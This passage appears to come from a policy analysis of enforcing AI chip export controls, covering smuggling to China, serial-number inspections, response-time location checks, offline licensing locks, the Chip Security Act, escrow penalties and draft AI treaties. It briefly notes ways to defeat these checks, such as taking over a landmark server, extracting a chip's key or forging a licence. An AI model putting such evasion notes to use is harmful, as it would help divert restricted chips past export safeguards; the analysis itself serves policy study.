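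Legal sales would probably reduce smuggling. Demand for black-market chips appeared to fall when the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. But before the April restriction, Nvidia had legally sold China H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, more than Epoch's estimate of everything smuggled in 2024. Replacing smuggled chips with a larger number of legal ones would defeat the aim of limiting China's computing power, if that is the aim.

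Legal sales would not necessarily keep Chinese buyers dependent on American chips either. After Washington lifted the H20 restriction, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, after Beijing allowed them, but that was only about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue.

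## Can suspension be made quicker, surer or automatic?

Officials often learn of a breach late, hesitate to punish it and cannot disable chips that the seller has already delivered. BIS took about two years to list Megaspeed, for example, and the listing did not switch off any chips. Inspections and location checks could speed up detection, and chips that need a renewed digital licence could extend the penalty to those already delivered. These measures would not make a government more willing to punish a valued customer, so other proposals change the size of the penalty, its timing or who controls it.

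### Inspectors, auditors and informants

An inspector in a data centre compares the chips' serial numbers with a list of those expected. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs and looking for altered labels. An inspector could also identify a working chip by testing for the secret key its maker built into it, which is harder to copy than a label.

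Inspectors can detect diversion without checking every chip, and better detection can make a cut-off a deterrent even when the operator doubts that the sender will impose it. Suppose an operator has diverted 3,000 of its 60,000 chips, or 5 per cent. A random sample of 60 serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the diversion earned the operator $0.4 billion, as cheating did in the earlier example, a $2 billion cut-off would deter the operator if it expected a 21 per cent chance of suspension after detection, compared with 67 per cent at the original detection rate.

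Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving the operator 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This should cause little disruption, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that the centre already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. But 48 hours is long enough to fly a chip from China to Malaysia. Requiring the operator to use an established courier, which records where it collects a parcel, would make that harder.

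BIS does not have enough staff to do much of this itself. It could accredit private export auditors to inspect sites, trace shipping documents and review how sellers check their customers, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. Auditors have a reason to be lenient if their clients choose and pay them. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself and barring them from any financial stake in the sale, as it already does for the laboratories that test H200-class chips.

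Employees may know about a diversion long before an auditor does. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $200 million fine would bring an informant at least $20 million. The incentive to expose a shell company would be much weaker, because BIS might collect nothing from it.

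### Checking location by response time

A chip's maker can also check the chip's location remotely. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with its secret key and replies. If the reply arrives time *t* after the message was sent, and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no further than *vt* / 2 from the landmark.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds from a chip whose owner has registered it in Johor, just across the border. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. If slow routers or signing the message took up some of that time, the chip is even closer. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least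 26 milliseconds through fibre, and more than 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. To fake a fast reply, the smuggler would have to take over a landmark, or extract the chip's key and answer from another device in Johor. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because the chip may have moved or the reply may have taken a roundabout route through the network. Inspectors would need to find out which.

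Researchers have built a rough version of location verification for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is little compared with the $787 million of chips that Megaspeed imported in one month.

Location checks have two gaps. First, a chip cannot respond until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so one that a smuggler diverts from a warehouse sends no response. The missing response would count as evidence if the buyer had to register each chip and make sure it responded by a deadline. Second, location checks cannot detect a restricted Chinese company renting a chip that has never left Johor. Auditors would have to examine how much computing power the operator supplies to each customer. Software can help them by recognising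 AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests that Ansari describes. But nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the work, and the software does not identify the customer.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some of these checks compulsory. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor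 smuggling*.

The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location signals. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could predict and prepare for. But that wording does not rule out random visits, so the department could fix the problem when it writes the rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the company's later conduct supports his account. On 30 November it said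 it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. The act requires a verification mechanism, which would help officials find diverted chips but could leave them running.

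### Chips that stop without a new licence

To reach delivered chips, a government could require hardware that works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a version called offline licensing:

1. A national regulator or treaty body issues a licence that lets the chip perform a fixed number of operations.
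2. The chip counts its operations as it works.
3. When it reaches the limit, it shuts down or slows sharply.
4. The operator asks for another licence, which the issuer can refuse if, for example, the chip has moved to a barred country.

The issuer can send the licence on a physical device, so the scheme also works for chips with no internet connection. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. A licence for that many operations would therefore let an operator run the chip at that speed for about a month after the last renewal, but lighter use would make it last longer.

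Offline licensing reverses the default for delivered chips, so that they stop unless someone renews their licences. In the earlier example, the operator lost the equivalent of 46,000 chips in a cut-off after 60,000 of 100,000 deliveries. If an expired licence cut the delivered chips' speed by 80 per cent, and their value by the same share, the loss would be 88,000. A cut-off after the last delivery would still cause a loss of 80,000, compared with 10,000 without licensing.

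Chipmakers already sell some features this way. Intel's On Demand programme lets customers unlock extra functions on its Xeon processors after purchase. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a licence scheme in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year and run on existing chips. But they rate its resistance to tampering as low. The owner of an older chip could also refuse to install the update.

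A scheme built into the circuits would be harder to defeat, but it is still a research project. In one design, about 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip would each check the licence, so breaking one would not disable the lock. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari finds no working prototype of this kind of metering and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take four more years to become widespread. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and firmware can access them.

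### Who would hold the switch?

A remote lock gives attackers a new target. Anyone who stole the key for signing licences could keep smuggled chips running, and a flaw in the lock could let a hostile government or a criminal disable thousands of chips at once. Delivering licences offline reduces the danger of a sudden attack, because the chip need not accept commands from a network, but a forged licence would still work.

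Buyers also have to consider what the issuer itself might do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post entitled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that hidden controls would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

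Reber accepted monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to use. Nvidia's new rule for cloud companies only loosely fits that description, because a customer that needs the chips has little choice but to agree. Still, software that reports a chip's location is much less threatening than a lock that can disable the chip.

Fear of locks is reasonable, even though Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing them, as does a Chinese government that wants companies to buy domestic chips. BIS can already revoke a licence without a breach, and a lock would extend that power to a data centre's entire stock of chips. The lock raises *L*, what the operator could lose, without reducing *r*, the chance of losing access despite complying, and it makes such a loss much worse. Some buyers would accept slower chips to avoid the risk.

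A supplier government could give buyers some reassurance by licensing chips for longer periods, publishing the grounds for refusal and allowing an appeal before expiry, but each of these would slow the penalty. It could also share control, so that a licence lapsed only if two of three governments refused to renew it. Buyers would then have less to fear from a sudden change of policy in Washington, though the United States could no longer act alone.

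### Penalties that officials would use

Even with a lock or a location check, a government can still forgive a breach. Small deliveries, money in escrow, stepped penalties and an independent trigger are meant to limit the temptation to do so. Several of these designs can be compared using the earlier bargaining formula, under which the operator settles by paying half the difference between its own loss and the sender's.

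| Penalty (invented figures) | Operator's loss | Sender's loss | Joint saving from settling | Operator's payment after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cut-off | $2.0bn | $1.0bn | $3.0bn | $0.5bn |
| Three-month pause in deliveries | $0.2bn | $0.1bn | $0.3bn | $0.05bn |
| $0.5bn deposit that goes to the sender | $0.5bn | Gains $0.5bn | None | $0.5bn |
| $0.5bn deposit that goes to a third party | $0.5bn | None | $0.5bn | $0.25bn |

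A seller could ship the 100,000 chips in 12 quarterly batches of about 8,300 and release each one only after a successful check. The sender loses little by holding back one batch, so officials should be more willing to do it. Repeated checks are also more likely to catch a continuing breach. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding it, four have a 76 per cent chance. But a three-month pause is too small a penalty to deter a $0.4 billion breach, so officials would have to keep withholding batches until the operator complied. They could also quietly end the pause by releasing the next batch. Requiring an official to certify compliance each time would help only if the certificate were honest, and American presidents certified Pakistan every year while its weapons programme advanced.

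If a deposit held in escrow, like ZTE's, passes to the sender after a breach, the sender gains exactly what the target loses, so renegotiating can't leave both better off. In the table, losing a $0.5 billion deposit costs the operator as much as a $2 billion cut-off that both sides expect to bargain away. But if only 30 per cent of breaches are detected, the deposit would have to exceed $1.3 billion to deter a breach worth $0.4 billion, even if the sender collected it after every detected breach.

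A sender that keeps a forfeited escrow deposit has a reason to allege breaches that did not happen. Paying the deposit to a third party removes that reason, but then the sender and the operator could both gain by agreeing to share the money. An independent finding of breach would be a better safeguard. Escrow works less well against a state-backed company whose government would replace the deposit. Forfeiture also cannot undo the training of an AI model on diverted chips.

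**Stepped penalties.** An agreement could delay one batch for a late report, stop deliveries for a refused inspection and end them for proven diversion. Officials would then have a penalty for small breaches, which the governments in the US-China truce lack because they can only restore everything or nothing. A narrow first step has worked for single factories in Mexico. But an operator might commit one large breach, expecting only the first penalty. Officials therefore need to be able to end deliveries immediately for diversion, though settling such a case would be as tempting as it would be without the lower steps.

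An independent panel of inspectors could decide whether a breach had occurred, so that the sender could not overlook it for diplomatic reasons. Iran's snapback shows that removing the veto over reimposing sanctions is not enough if opponents can still block the monitors, so the panel would need secure funding and appointments. The sender and target could still agree to waive the penalty, but only after the panel had published its finding, which other buyers could see. If the panel also issued the hardware licences, it could refuse to renew them, and the chips would stop without either government having to act. The two governments could still agree to replace the panel.

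The United States seems unlikely to give a foreign body that power over American chips, but Congress has considered a domestic alternative. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress use a joint resolution to stop a president from granting some chip licences. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities to prevail. Lawmakers revised the bill in November before adding it to the defence package, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

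### What proposed AI treaties do after a breach

Several researchers have proposed treaties that would use access to chips to enforce limits on advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless an international AI agency had found that the country complied with safety and security standards. Restriction would therefore be the default, and members could reassess a country that later complied.

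Belfield argues that the threat would last because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within months or years, so countries could not avoid it by stockpiling. This is persuasive for a company racing to build the most capable model, but less so for an operator that can profit well from older chips or a government that needs them for one military project. Belfield presents the agreement as an outline that needs much more research. Like any other sender, its members would be tempted to overlook a breach, because the chip-producing countries would lose sales if they found that a large customer had broken the rules.

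*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and keeps all but small groups of chips in monitored buildings. Members could normally buy chips from each other. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial, but the treaty's technical body could still authorise them.

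Under the draft, the owner of delivered chips must switch them off if the technical body decides that it cannot verify how they are being used, even if nobody has proved a breach. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this exit requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. It would also depend on the cooperation of a government that had already decided to leave.

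A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council can then require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to switch off chips.

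If the Council is deadlocked, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to destroy humanity, may act alone. That member should normally try sanctions first, but the draft also permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Under this arrangement, the agreed penalties are easiest to block in a dispute between the two most powerful members, where acting alone would be most dangerous. The draft specifies when military action must end, but not which breaches would bring which of the Council's milder penalties, or when those penalties would be lifted.

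Scher and colleagues considered stronger automatic measures but left them out of the withdrawal terms. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several governments. Either measure would let both countries impose a penalty without relying on the Council, but it would also let each disable the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis.

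Technical proposals are generally more developed than proposals about punishment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight plans for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include switches that can disable chips, and three include offline licensing. They deliberately leave out penalties and the institutions that would impose them. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain how a chip would stop when its licence ran out, but leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body should issue the next licence. The choice of issuer could matter as much to a buyer deciding whether to cheat as the quality of the licensing mechanism, because a national regulator can trade a renewal for something its government wants more than enforcement.
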